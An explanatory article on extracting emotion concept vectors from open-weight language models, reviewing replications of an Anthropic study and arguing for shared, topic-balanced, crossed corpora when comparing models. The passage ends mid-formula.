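# Building a shared set of test texts for comparing concept vectors across open-weight language models

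## How a concept vector is extracted from a language model

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates texts about one concept from texts about others. To find one, researchers run many texts about the concept through the model and average the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes each text. They then subtract the average over a whole set of concepts. Researchers can use the vector to measure how far the model's activations point along it on a text that wasn't used to build it. A vector used this way is called a probe.

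The best-known use of the method so far is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose emotions because these seemed to matter for how the model behaves as an assistant, and they note that a similar procedure could extract many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness.

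Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outsiders can send it text but cannot record its activations. To find out whether other models arrange emotions similarly, they need open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and texts to run through them. The choice of texts depends on how the extraction uses each one.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. The list starts as an entry in a lookup table and is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then updates the list, each adding an adjustment computed partly from the lists of earlier tokens. As a result, "letter" ends up with different numbers in a story about a resignation than in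 a story about the alphabet. The list that the layers update is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated much of the Anthropic study on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model has 46 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,608 numbers for every token. A single story of 150 tokens therefore produces about 32 million numbers. The extraction reduces these to one short summary per story, and then to one vector per concept. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions, and a concept vector as an arrow in that space.

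### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, so in this study it was both the generator model (which writes the texts) and the subject model (whose activations researchers measure). Sofroniew and colleagues gave it a prompt with blanks for the number of stories, a topic and an emotion. The 100 topics are everyday situations, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or a student accused of plagiarism. Pairing every emotion with every topic gives 17,100 pairs, or cells. With 12 stories per cell, the corpus contains 205,200 stories, each roughly a paragraph long. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories have to convey the emotion through the character's behavior, body, speech and thoughts. The team checked ten stories for each of thirty emotions by hand, about 0.15% of the total.

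Then they ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. For every story they averaged over token positions, leaving out the first 49, because an opening sentence often sets the scene before any emotion is apparent. Write h(s, t) for the residual stream of story s at token t, at some fixed layer, and T for the story's length in tokens. The story's summary is

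a(s) = [h(s, 50) + h(s, 51) + … + h(s, T)] / (T − 49)

Next comes an average over all the stories for one emotion c, which in this design number 1,200, and an average of those averages over all 171 emotions:

m(c) = mean of a(s) over the stories written for c

g = mean of m(c) over all the emotions

The raw vector for the emotion is the difference:

v(c) = m(c) − g

Most of m(c) reflects features the stories share regardless of emotion, such as being in English, being fiction, and having characters with names and neighbors. All 171 means include these shared features, so the subtraction removes them. The stories also pair each emotion with the same hundred topics equally often. If a story's summary were simply the sum of a part due to the topic and a part due to the emotion, the topic parts would add the same amount to every m(c), and the subtraction would remove them too.

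Anything that the stories for one emotion share and the other stories lack stays in that emotion's vector, even if it is not emotional. Of the five sample "angry" stories that Sofroniew and colleagues printed, two have a character ripping up paper and a third has a mug shattering in a sink. If that proportion held across the corpus, the "angry" vector would partly represent things being broken or torn. They acknowledge that their vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

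They did take one step against it. They had the model process a set of emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and applied principal component analysis to the activations. This technique takes a cloud of points and finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is a principal component, and each accounts for a share of the total variance. The team kept the top components until together they explained half the variance of the neutral activations, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. If u(1), …, u(k) are the components, each of length one, the cleaned vector is

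w(c) = v(c) − [u(1) · v(c)] u(1) − … − [u(k) · v(c)] u(k)

where the dot stands for the ordinary product of two vectors (multiply matching entries, add up). The reasoning is that whatever varies a lot among texts without emotion is probably not emotion. In practice the step seems to have been a refinement. It smoothed some of the jumpiness of the probes from one token to the next, and the team's qualitative findings held without it.

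A concept vector can be extracted at any layer, so researchers have to choose one. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly report results from a layer "about two-thirds of the way through the model". Anthropic does not disclose how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has. For Gemma, which has 46 layers, Hollowell took the phrase to mean layer 31.

A layer that high is useful because it takes in the context as well as the current word, while an early layer mostly gives the emotional flavor of the current word. In one experiment, the team wrote two versions of a message about a ten-year marriage, in which things had lately been "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical sentences about an anniversary party. At the differing word, the "happy" probe separated the two versions most in the early layers. Over the shared sentences, the early layers showed hardly any difference, while the late layers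 kept a substantial one.

### A two-dimensional example

In an invented example, a model has only two numbers per token, and the means for the concepts angry, calm and sleepy are (4, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). The grand mean is (2, 2). The neutral texts vary only in the direction (0, 1), perhaps because the second number varies with how formal the prose is.

| Concept | Mean m(c) | Minus grand mean, v(c) | Neutral direction removed, w(c) |
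|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Calm | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Sleepy | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |

In the last step for "angry", the dot product of (0, 1) and (2, −1) is −1, so the formula subtracts −1 times (0, 1) from (2, −1), which gives (2, 0).

Cleaning the vector helps when it is used as a probe to score new text. The score is the dot product of the text's activation and the vector, divided by the vector's length. Suppose two texts have activations (3, 0) and (3, 5), where the first number measures anger and the second measures formality. The texts are equally angry, but the uncleaned vector (2, −1) scores them 2.68 and 0.45, so the formal one hardly registers as angry. The cleaned vector scores both at 3.

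The vectors for calm and sleepy, however, started out different and became identical, because they differed only along the neutral direction. If the second number represented formality, the cleanup removed an irrelevant difference. If it represented something related to drowsiness, and the neutral texts happened to vary in that too, the cleanup removed what the researcher wanted to measure. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and only the choice of neutral texts can make one more likely than the other.

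The three raw vectors also add up to zero, because each is a difference from their common average. A concept vector therefore depends on the other words in the list. Without "sleepy", the grand mean of the remaining two words becomes (2.5, 1.5), and the raw vector for "calm" moves from (−1, 0) to (−1.5, 0.5), even though the calm stories and the model haven't changed. Two studies with different word lists will get different vectors for a word they have in common, even on the same model.

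So far this section has covered reading a vector, which means measuring activations that the model produces anyway. Steering means adding the vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, cites steering results to support the claim that the vectors influence behavior and do not merely accompany it.

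### Summarising 171 vectors

The 171 emotion vectors have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can judge by eye whether they make sense. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore ran principal component analysis a second time, this time on the emotion vectors themselves, to see what the leading directions correspond to. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance according to the chart's caption (27% according to its axis label, as Hollowell noticed) and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% or 14% and runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones.

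Psychologists have long described emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated it is. "Furious" and "gloomy" are both unpleasant, but only "furious" is high in arousal. The study's human benchmark is a set of ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, in which 300 respondents rated 151 emotion terms. Forty-five of those terms are also among the 171 words. Across these 45, an emotion's position on the first component correlates with its human valence rating at r = 0.81, and its position on the second correlates with its arousal rating at r = 0.66. An r of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

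Later studies try to match these two correlations, but both are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and from about 0.45 to 0.80 for arousal. A replication that got 0.70 for valence or 0.55 for arousal would not clearly differ from the original result.

The arousal figure also depends on procedure. Sofroniew and colleagues note that arousal falls on a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. On Gemma, Hollowell computed the components from all 171 vectors and then selected the 45 rated words. When he computed them from those 45 words alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. The analysis also does not determine which end of a component is positive, so the sign must be set by convention, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not state one.

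The correlation between a language model's emotion vectors and human ratings is less impressive than it may sound. The original team did not find it particularly surprising, and expected that a simple embedding model might produce similar structure from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone. They treat the correlations as a sanity check, which seems right, because vectors that failed would be suspect but we can learn little from a pass about what is peculiar to one model.

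Correlating with human ratings compares a model with people. For comparing one model with another there is a further obstacle, which is that their coordinates have no common meaning. The 300th number in Gemma's residual stream bears no relation to the 300th number in some other model's, and the second model may not even keep the same quantity of numbers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing tables of similarities in place of the vectors. For each pair of concepts within one model, compute the cosine similarity

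cos(c, d) = [w(c) · w(d)] / [length of w(c) × length of w(d)]

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For 171 emotions this gives a table with 14,535 distinct pairs. Do the same in the other model, and correlate the two tables entry by entry.

The toy example shows how comparing tables of cosines can reveal a match that comparing vectors directly would miss. The raw vectors are (2, −1) for "angry", (−1, 0) for "calm" and (−1, 1) for "sleepy". A second model could store exactly the same information with its two numbers swapped, giving (−1, 2), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The cosine between the two models' "calm" vectors is then 0, as if they were unrelated. Yet the cosines within each model are the same: −0.89 for angry and calm, −0.95 for angry and sleepy, and 0.71 for calm and sleepy.

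Sofroniew and colleagues had only one model, so they used RSA to compare its layers. They compared the similarity tables from 14 evenly spaced layers and found that the arrangement of emotions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. They scored the match between tables by cosine similarity rather than correlation, a choice that made almost no difference when Hollowell checked it on Gemma.

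Another of their comparisons shows a limit of RSA. They used dialogues to build separate vectors for the emotion of the current speaker and the emotion of the other participant. The two kinds of vector are nearly orthogonal, so a probe of one kind would be nearly useless for reading the other, yet their similarity tables look much alike. RSA can show that two sets of vectors arrange the concepts in the same pattern, but not whether the vectors themselves are the same. A high score can also come largely from the coarse division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which dominates both tables.

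### What Anthropic published and what it kept

The paper studies a closed model but publishes much of its material. The appendix contains all 171 words, the 100 topics, and the full prompts for the stories, the neutral dialogues and a further set of emotional dialogues. The main text includes the twelve test scenarios, which are short prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. The paper also includes sixty sample stories, five for each of twelve emotions.

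Anthropic released 60 of the 205,200 stories, about 0.03%. Hollowell notes that it did not release the rest of the corpus, the neutral transcripts or the code. Some procedural details are also missing, so he had to choose the number of layers, the sign convention and how to apply the neutral cleanup across layers. He lists each such decision. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a replication on Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, also opens by noting that the method is public only as a high-level description without code.

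The gap appears to remain open in October 2026. Hollowell counted eight later papers that took up the Anthropic study, but he still had to generate his own 205,200 stories and 500 neutral dialogues from the published prompts. Full-size sets of texts now exist, but they come from third parties. One is *emo-qwen*, which apathyofthestars shares on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. It contains 205,140 stories and a neutral set, made for a replication on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, and is available to anyone who accepts the access conditions and agrees to share contact details. Hollowell released his finished vectors as a file, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, but instead of his stories he released only a recipe for generating new ones.

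Following such a recipe does not reproduce the original stories, because text generation involves chance and the same prompt sent twice to the same model returns different stories. Since the vectors are averages over particular stories, Hollowell cannot tell how much of any difference between his numbers and Anthropic's comes from the models and how much from the texts.

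## Why every model must read the same texts

Suppose two research groups each extract emotion vectors from a different open-weight model, and one group's vectors match human arousal ratings much better. The gap may come from the models. It may also come from the texts, if one group's stories had more shouting and racing hearts, or from the pipeline, which is everything that happens between the text and the final number. For example, the groups may have picked different layers, averaged over different tokens or run the models at different numerical precision. With one result from each group, nobody can separate the effects of the model, the texts and the pipeline.

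Published studies often use different models, emotions and texts. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, Llama 3.1 8B read 2,875 stories by Claude Opus 4.5 covering 23 emotions. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models from 7,417 texts in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. If two emotions turned out to be closer together in Llama than in Qwen, the cause could be the models or the difference between Claude's stories and Reddit comments.

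### Three ways to assign texts to models

Running the same code on every model removes most of the pipeline differences. Researchers can choose the texts in three ways: each model reads stories it wrote itself, all the models read one corpus, or every model reads every corpus. Statisticians call the third option a crossed design.

To see what each option can measure, write y(m, c) for the result when model m reads corpus c, such as the correlation with human arousal ratings, and suppose that it is a sum:

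y(m, c) = baseline + model(m) + corpus(c) + match(m, c)

The match term allows for a corpus that happens to suit one model better than another. If models A and B read their own stories, a and b, the difference between their results is

y(A, a) − y(B, b) = [model(A) − model(B)] + [corpus(a) − corpus(b)] + [match(A, a) − match(B, b)]

When two models read different corpora, researchers can measure only the sum of three differences: the difference between the models, the difference between the corpora, and the difference in how well each model matches its corpus. They want to measure only the first. If both models read the same corpus, the difference between corpora is zero, which leaves the model difference and any difference in match. In a crossed design, where every model reads every corpus, researchers can also check whether the difference between the models stays the same from one corpus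 to the next, and so whether match matters.

Copying the Anthropic study exactly would mean having each model read stories it wrote itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. When Hollowell adapted the study to Gemma 2 27B, he avoided this by keeping Claude as the generator. He reasoned that if each model wrote its own texts, differences in the writing would mix with differences in how the models represent the texts.

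*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) makes the widest use of a single shared corpus so far. Jeong gave twelve models from six families the same passages for 21 emotions and compared the models' similarity tables by RSA. Across five of the families, the tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B, from the sixth family, correlated with every other model's at only about 0.20. Because all twelve models read the same passages, a difference in texts can't explain the low correlation. The more likely cause is that this model's activations nearly all point the same way, which makes cosine similarities unreliable.

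But a shared corpus can make models look more alike than they are. If many of the angry stories mention broken crockery, every model's "angry" vector will reflect the crockery as well as the anger, and the similarity tables will agree partly for that reason. This may explain some of the agreement that Jeong found. With a crossed design, researchers can check by comparing model A's table from one corpus with model B's table from another. If the tables still agree, that agreement cannot come from the quirks of a single set of stories.

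### Apertus and Gemma on each other's stories

The crossed design is rare, but *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used it on two small open-weight models. Apertus-8B has 32 layers, and its developers have published its training data and code as well as its weights. Google's Gemma-4-E4B has 42 layers. Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions, from a prompt close to Anthropic's. Then each model read both sets of stories.

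The team built the vectors at every layer much as Anthropic did, with 40 neutral stories for the cleanup. They correlated the first principal component with valence ratings and the second with arousal ratings, both from the NRC lexicon, which covers many more words than the 1977 benchmark. The table gives the highest correlation they report across layers for each combination. The columns show which model read the stories.

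| Stories written by | Apertus-8B, arousal | Gemma-4-E4B, arousal | Apertus-8B, valence | Gemma-4-E4B, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

When both models read the same stories, the gap between them is 0.04, with Gemma ahead on the Apertus stories and Apertus ahead on the Gemma stories. If each model had read only its own stories, the team would have compared 0.17 for Apertus with 0.41 for Gemma. From that gap of 0.24, a reader would probably conclude that Gemma represents arousal and Apertus barely does.

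Each model averages 0.31 across the two corpora. Across the two models, the Apertus stories average 0.19 and the Gemma stories 0.43, a difference of 0.24. In the formula, the model bracket and the match bracket are both zero, so the texts account for the whole gap.

The published layer-by-layer values include slightly higher peaks in two of the arousal cells. Apertus reaches 0.21 on its own stories, at the first layer, and Gemma reaches 0.43 on its own. With these peaks, the gap between the models is 0.22 when each reads its own stories, and the gaps are about 0.005 and 0.02 when both read the same corpus, which slightly strengthens the conclusion.

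Valence depends much less on the stories. All four peaks lie between 0.72 and 0.83. Gemma leads by 0.07 on either corpus, though a difference this small may not be meaningful. If each model had read only its own stories, the lead would have been 0.11, with about 0.04 of it due to the texts.

The models also differ in where valence appears, and this difference remains when the stories are swapped. In Gemma, the valence correlation peaks at layer 13 on one corpus and layer 16 on the other, then drops below 0.15 at layer 17. In Apertus, it stays at about 0.1 or lower from layer 2 to layer 17 and passes 0.57 by layer 21. A researcher who read Gemma only at two-thirds depth, following Sofroniew and colleagues, would have used layer 28, where the correlation is about 0.02 on one corpus and 0.10 on the other, and might have concluded that Gemma has no valence axis. Because van der Ben and colleagues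 swept all the layers on both corpora, they can attribute the depth pattern to the models with some confidence, but they can't say whether architecture, training data or later training causes it.

The study is small, with only one corpus per generator, so it can't distinguish a generator that always writes arousal-rich stories from one that happened to produce a batch of them. Nine stories per emotion can cover at most nine of the hundred topics, so the topics do not cancel out as they do when every emotion appears with every topic. The Apertus stories are also longer, averaging about 215 words and ranging from 65 to 665, while Gemma's average about 144 and range from 81 to 298. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma wrote stories with more varied intensity and more bodily signs of arousal, but they have not analysed the stories to check, and length might matter instead.

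Picking the best layer also inflates the correlations. With about 170 words, a correlation of roughly 0.15 is significant at the usual 5% level, and the team took the best of 31 layers for Apertus and of 40 for Gemma. Neighboring layers are too similar to count as independent attempts, but the arousal peaks on the Apertus stories could still be mostly noise. The peaks above 0.4 on the Gemma stories are too high to explain this way. The exact sizes of the correlations are therefore uncertain, but the result shows that a large apparent difference between two models can come from the texts.

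### Regenerating a corpus from the same prompt

Van der Ben and colleagues compared corpora from two different generators. Hollowell had a milder version of the problem, because he kept the same generator, prompt and design and changed only the stories. He ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

Much of the original pattern reappeared. The first component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26.7% of the variance and the second for 13.4%, close to the original shares. On the same 45 rated words, the first component correlates with human valence at r = 0.72 (against Anthropic's 0.81) and the second with arousal at r = 0.67 (against 0.66). When Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten clusters, the joy, anger and fear clusters resembled Anthropic's, but many of the others grouped the emotions differently. He also tested the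 vectors on human and conversational text from outside the corpus. Emotions with similar vectors tended to activate on the same tokens, and the similarity between vectors correlated with the similarity between their activations at 0.91.

Hollowell's correlation for arousal is almost identical to the original, but he does not count it as replicated because the match holds only in the later layers and with the full word list. Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions, found no single component that tracked arousal better than r = 0.54 in three other models. When Hollowell refitted his own analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, his median arousal correlation fell to 0.43, so the apparent difference between models came largely from the length of the word list.

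The gap in valence, 0.81 against 0.72, is harder to explain. Arranged as a crossed design, the comparison has two empty cells:

| Subject model | Anthropic's original stories | Hollowell's regenerated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 27B | not measured | 0.72 |

Only Anthropic can fill the upper cell, because Claude is a closed model, and only Anthropic can supply the unreleased stories needed for the lower one. Until then, the model and the stories change together, as they do when each model reads its own writing.

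The new stories probably matter less here than the change of generator did for Apertus and Gemma. With 1,200 stories per emotion, random differences between stories mostly average out. Systematic differences remain, and could come from the sampling settings or the way the team filtered the output, which outsiders can't check without Anthropic's code. Hollowell can't measure the effect of the random differences with only one corpus on each side, but he could estimate it by generating the corpus a second time and running Gemma on both versions.

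The gap may be due to chance. Hollowell bootstrapped the correlation by resampling the 45 words with replacement 10,000 times. For valence, the middle 95% of the resulting correlations ran from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Anthropic's 0.81. The full uncertainty is wider, because this interval accounts only for variation in which words have ratings and not for variation in the stories Claude wrote.

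The interval is also not very sensitive for comparing two results on the same 45 words. Resampling both models' scores together would be a more sensitive test, but it would require Claude's score for each word, which Anthropic published only as points in a chart. Hollowell noticed that the most pleasant emotions form a separate cluster in that chart, which raises a linear correlation, while Gemma's are spread more evenly. Results for the two empty cells are needed to tell whether the cluster is due to Claude or to the original stories.

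### Evidence that vectors transfer between corpora

Several studies suggest that the choice of texts hardly matters, because vectors built on one corpus work well on others. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built a valence vector for each of three human-written corpora by subtracting the average embedding of its negative sentences from that of its positive ones. The corpora were one of Facebook posts, one of letters, blogs, news and fiction, and one of literary texts that include Hemingway, Plath and nineteenth-century Danish hymns. They scored each corpus with all three vectors and compared the scores with human ratings, which gave nine correlations between 0.64 and 0.70. Replacing a corpus's own vector with one from another corpus lowered the correlation by at most 0.04.

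Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found the same for six basic emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They extracted emotion vectors from texts written by a language model and tested them on tweets, dialogues and people's descriptions of events. They measured how often a text expressing a vector's emotion scored higher on that vector than a text expressing another emotion, so guessing would give 50%. Across 46 comparisons with vectors built from the test datasets themselves, the vectors from model-written texts were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate, and in one case they were 8 points more accurate. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) adds evidence that emotions occupy similar regions of Llama 3.1's activation space across datasets, languages and writing styles.

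This is good evidence that an emotion vector captures something more general than the texts used to build it. Anyone who wants a probe that separates happy texts from sad ones can probably build it from any available labeled texts.

Comparing models requires more precision because the differences are small. A loss of 0.04 hardly matters when scoring Facebook posts, but it is as large as the whole arousal difference between Apertus and Gemma on a shared corpus, over half of their valence difference, and nearly half of the gap between Hollowell's valence result and Anthropic's. Even vectors that transfer well can vary enough between corpora to produce a false difference between models.

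The transfer studies also mostly test easy cases. The nine correlations from Lyngbaek and colleagues are for valence, in a single sentence-embedding model. Their arousal vectors, tested on the same corpora they were built from, reached correlations of 0.65 on Facebook posts but only 0.36 on the mixed corpus. Some of that drop probably comes from the ratings, since raters agreed far less about arousal in the mixed corpus. Maheswaran and Desarkar chose the best layer separately for each test. Telling anger from happiness is also a coarse task, so a vector that had picked up incidental content, such as broken crockery, would usually still pass.

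Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of emotions is the same whichever stories the models read, and that only the recovered valence axis depends on the corpus. They base the first claim on tables comparing each layer with every other layer, which look similar for both sets of stories. But two corpora could produce similar tables even if the emotions were arranged differently in each. A direct test would compare the arrangements from the two corpora at the same layer.

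### The case for letting each model write its own stories

A reasonable argument for the own-stories design is that, if the aim is to find a model's own concept of anger, the best examples may be the stories it writes when asked for an angry character. Claude's angry characters may rip up paper, while another model's go silent. A test that used Claude's stories for every model would then measure how well each one understands Claude's concept of anger.

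Van der Ben and colleagues did not find that models respond best to their own writing. The average correlation for arousal was 0.29 when a model read its own stories and 0.33 when it read the other model's, and the two averages for valence were equal. Apertus scored higher on Gemma's stories than on its own for both arousal and valence.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the scores measure agreement with human ratings. If Apertus had an unusual concept of arousal, stories that captured it faithfully could lower its score. The study shows only that a model's own stories do not bring out more human-like structure.

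The strongest evidence against using the same texts for every model comes from Jeong, who compared vectors taken while models read fixed passages with vectors taken while they wrote stories. The two sets agreed poorly, with correlations between their similarity tables of 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. So a model's activations may be organized quite differently when it writes about an emotion than when it reads about one. But the two procedures also differed in which token and layer Jeong measured and in what Jeong subtracted, and Jeong found that such choices can by themselves remove most of the agreement. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have each model write its stories, then read them back the same way it reads the other models' stories.

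A crossed design includes that measurement if the subject models are also generators. Each model's row in the table then shows its result on its own stories alongside its results on other generators' stories. Researchers who care about a model's own concept can look at the first result and compare it with the rest of the row to see whether the model's own stories make any difference.

### Corpora from several generators

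If one generator writes the whole shared corpus, a result may not hold for texts in other styles, so Hollowell describes his own result as Gemma's representation of emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction". He proposes regenerating the corpus with a second generator or with human writers, extracting vectors with the same frozen pipeline and comparing them at matched layers. This would show how much the vectors change with the writer, and he could drop the qualification if they stayed the same.

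Human-written texts would also address a concern of van der Ben and colleagues, who note that both of their corpora came from models and that a model-independent set would be a stronger control. Existing collections such as GoEmotions are cheap, but their comments don't cover the same topics for each emotion. "Gratitude" comments, for example, may come mostly from threads where somebody asked for help. Commissioned stories on a fixed list of topics would avoid this but cost much more.

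Adding subject models to a crossed design does not require new stories, since a subject model need not also be a generator. For example, three generators could each write two corpora to the same design, and five subject models could read all six. Comparing the two corpora from each generator shows how much results vary by chance when the same model writes again, and comparing corpora from different generators shows how much results vary with the writer.

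The thirty reading runs are feasible. Hollowell's whole project took about 30 GPU-hours, mostly to run 205,200 stories through a 27-billion-parameter model, so thirty runs of that size would take at most about 900 GPU-hours. Smaller models or shorter corpora would need far less.

Researchers can also use more than one corpus to choose a layer. Khan and colleagues scored each layer on held-out GoEmotions comments and on a separate set of dialogues, and based the choice on the lower of the two scores, so a layer that worked on only one kind of text would have scored badly. The same caution applies to comparisons between models. The smallest difference found on any corpus is a safer estimate than the largest, and a difference that changes sign between corpora, as the arousal difference between Apertus and Gemma did, should not count as a difference between models.

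## Designing the stories

If every story about pain in a shared corpus takes place in a hospital, each model's "pain" vector will point partly toward hospitals. The main safeguard is a grid like Anthropic's, in which the generator writes at least one story for each combination of concept and topic, so that all concepts share the same topics.

### What the grid cancels

Suppose half the stories for concept A take place in a hospital, and 90% of the stories for concept B do. Write e(A) and e(B) for what the concepts themselves contribute to the average activations, and h for what a hospital setting adds compared with other settings. The difference between the two averages is

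m(A) − m(B) = [e(A) + 0.5 h] − [e(B) + 0.9 h] = [e(A) − e(B)] − 0.4 h

The comparison unintentionally includes a hospital direction with a weight of −0.4. In a balanced grid, hospital topics make up the same share of the stories for concepts A and B, so the weight is 0 whatever that share is.

A weight of −0.4 can do a lot of harm, because a setting may change the activations more than an emotion does. In an invented model with two numbers per text, the first is 1 for stories about A and −1 for stories about B, and the second is 5 in a hospital and 0 elsewhere. The averages are (1, 2.5) for A and (−1, 4.5) for B, so the difference is (2, −2). Used as a probe, this vector gives −2.83 to a story about A in a hospital and −0.71 to a story about B in an office, so the B story scores as closer to A. With equal shares of hospital stories, the difference is (2, 0), and the scores are 1 for A and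 −1 for B in any setting.

With any number of concepts, a topic's weight in a concept's vector is its share of that concept's stories minus its average share across all the concepts. If A and B are the only concepts, the average share is 70%, so the hospital direction has weight −0.2 in A's vector and +0.2 in B's.

The cancellation is exact only if a story's activations are the sum of a concept part and a topic part, and often they won't be. Angry stories about a neighbor's fence may contain a slammed gate that doesn't appear in calm stories about the fence or in angry stories about a restaurant review. The gate stays in the "angry" vector, though with a hundred topics its weight is only 0.01. A detail that recurs on every topic, as the torn paper in Anthropic's sample "angry" stories might, keeps its full weight, and no arrangement of topics will remove it.

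Using the same topics for every concept also doesn't ensure that the stories have the same mix of settings. One of Anthropic's topics is a person who finds a wallet full of cash. A generator could set the story about loneliness in a hospital corridor and the one about playfulness at a fair, which would again make hospitals more common for some concepts than others. Designers can specify the place in the topic, or label the places afterward and compare how often each appears for each concept.

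### A repair in a public commit log

*Amygdala Training Stories* (2026), a small hand-written corpus for training emotion vectors, has a public change log that documents an example of the problem. Until 18 April 2026, the concepts "cozy", "sensual" and "grief-stricken" each had stories in only one scenario, a Sunday afternoon. According to the developer's note on that day's change, the "cozy" direction had become entangled with sitting alone on a couch under a blanket, and a cluster of slow scenes at home was making the directions for the three concepts and "resigned" more similar.

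This follows from the arithmetic. All of these concepts' stories were set on a Sunday afternoon, but a smaller share of the other concepts' stories were, so the setting entered each of these concepts' vectors with a large positive weight and made the vectors look alike.

The developer added two scenarios for each concept. "Cozy" and "sensual" gained a kitchen at 3 a.m. and a park after rain, while "grief-stricken" gained a long meeting and a commute eleven days after a death. This reduces the weight of Sunday afternoon but makes the comparison between "cozy" and "grief-stricken" less balanced. When both had only Sunday stories, the setting canceled out in their difference. Now, if each scenario has the same number of stories, the kitchen and the park enter the difference with weight +1/3 each, and the meeting and the commute with −1/3 each. The corpus covers nine of the fifteen possible combinations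 of concept and scenario.

Completing the grid would require a cozy story set in a long meeting, which may sound contrived. Anthropic's grid contains stranger pairings, such as a blissful tenant who receives an eviction notice. Hollowell hand-coded 300 stories from his regenerated corpus, checking for contrivance among other faults, and judged that 298 clearly conveyed their emotion. In one of the two failures, the situation implied exasperation but the character never showed it. In the other, a perplexed character came across as guilty. Strained pairings therefore seem to spoil few stories, though Hollowell was the only coder. If a topic can't work for some concept, it is safest to drop that topic for all concepts.

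### Published designs compared

*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open-weight, 60-layer Gemma4-31B, has the largest new grid besides Hollowell's. It used another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, to write ten stories for each of Anthropic's 17,100 cells.

| Corpus | Concepts | Topics | Stories per cell | Stories per concept | Total stories | Balanced over topics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
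| Sofroniew and colleagues; regenerated by Hollowell | 171 | 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 205,200 | Yes |
| *Gemotions* | 171 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 171,000 | Yes |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | 23 | 25 | 5 | 125 | 2,875 | Yes |
| Van der Ben and colleagues, each generator | 171 | At most 9 per concept | – | 9 | 1,539 | Not over 100 topics |

A small corpus can be balanced. *Reading Between The Lines* has about 1.4% as many stories as Anthropic's corpus, but each of its 23 emotions appears equally often with each of its 25 topics. A grid of 12 concepts and 100 topics, with one story per cell, would also be balanced and would need only 1,200 stories.

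Van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion. That is enough to balance nine topics, if all 171 emotions have the same nine, but not a hundred. If a generator drew nine topics at random from the hundred for each emotion, two emotions would share fewer than one topic on average. About sixteen topics would then affect the difference between the two emotions' vectors, each with a weight of roughly plus or minus 0.11. Together they would add random variation of about 0.45 times the typical effect of a single topic, whereas the full grid adds none.

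A grid can also lose its balance after generation. Hollowell stripped generator artifacts from 0.09% of his stories and confirmed that all 17,100 cells still held exactly 12. The public *emo-qwen* corpus is 60 stories short of a full grid. Sixty gaps scattered at random would hardly matter, but if they were all in one concept's stories, that concept would lose 5% of its material, perhaps on just a few topics. Averaging in two steps guards against this:

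m(c) = mean over topics of [mean of a(s) over the stories in cell (c, topic)]

Every topic then counts equally for every concept, however many stories survive in each cell, provided that no cell is empty.

### How many topics, and how many stories per cell

Once the grid is balanced, the remaining error in a concept's average has two main sources. Some of it comes from combinations such as anger and fences, which only more topics can average out. The rest comes from differences between stories in the same cell, which more stories of any kind will average out. With T topics and n stories per cell, the variance of the average is roughly

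I / T + S / (T × n)

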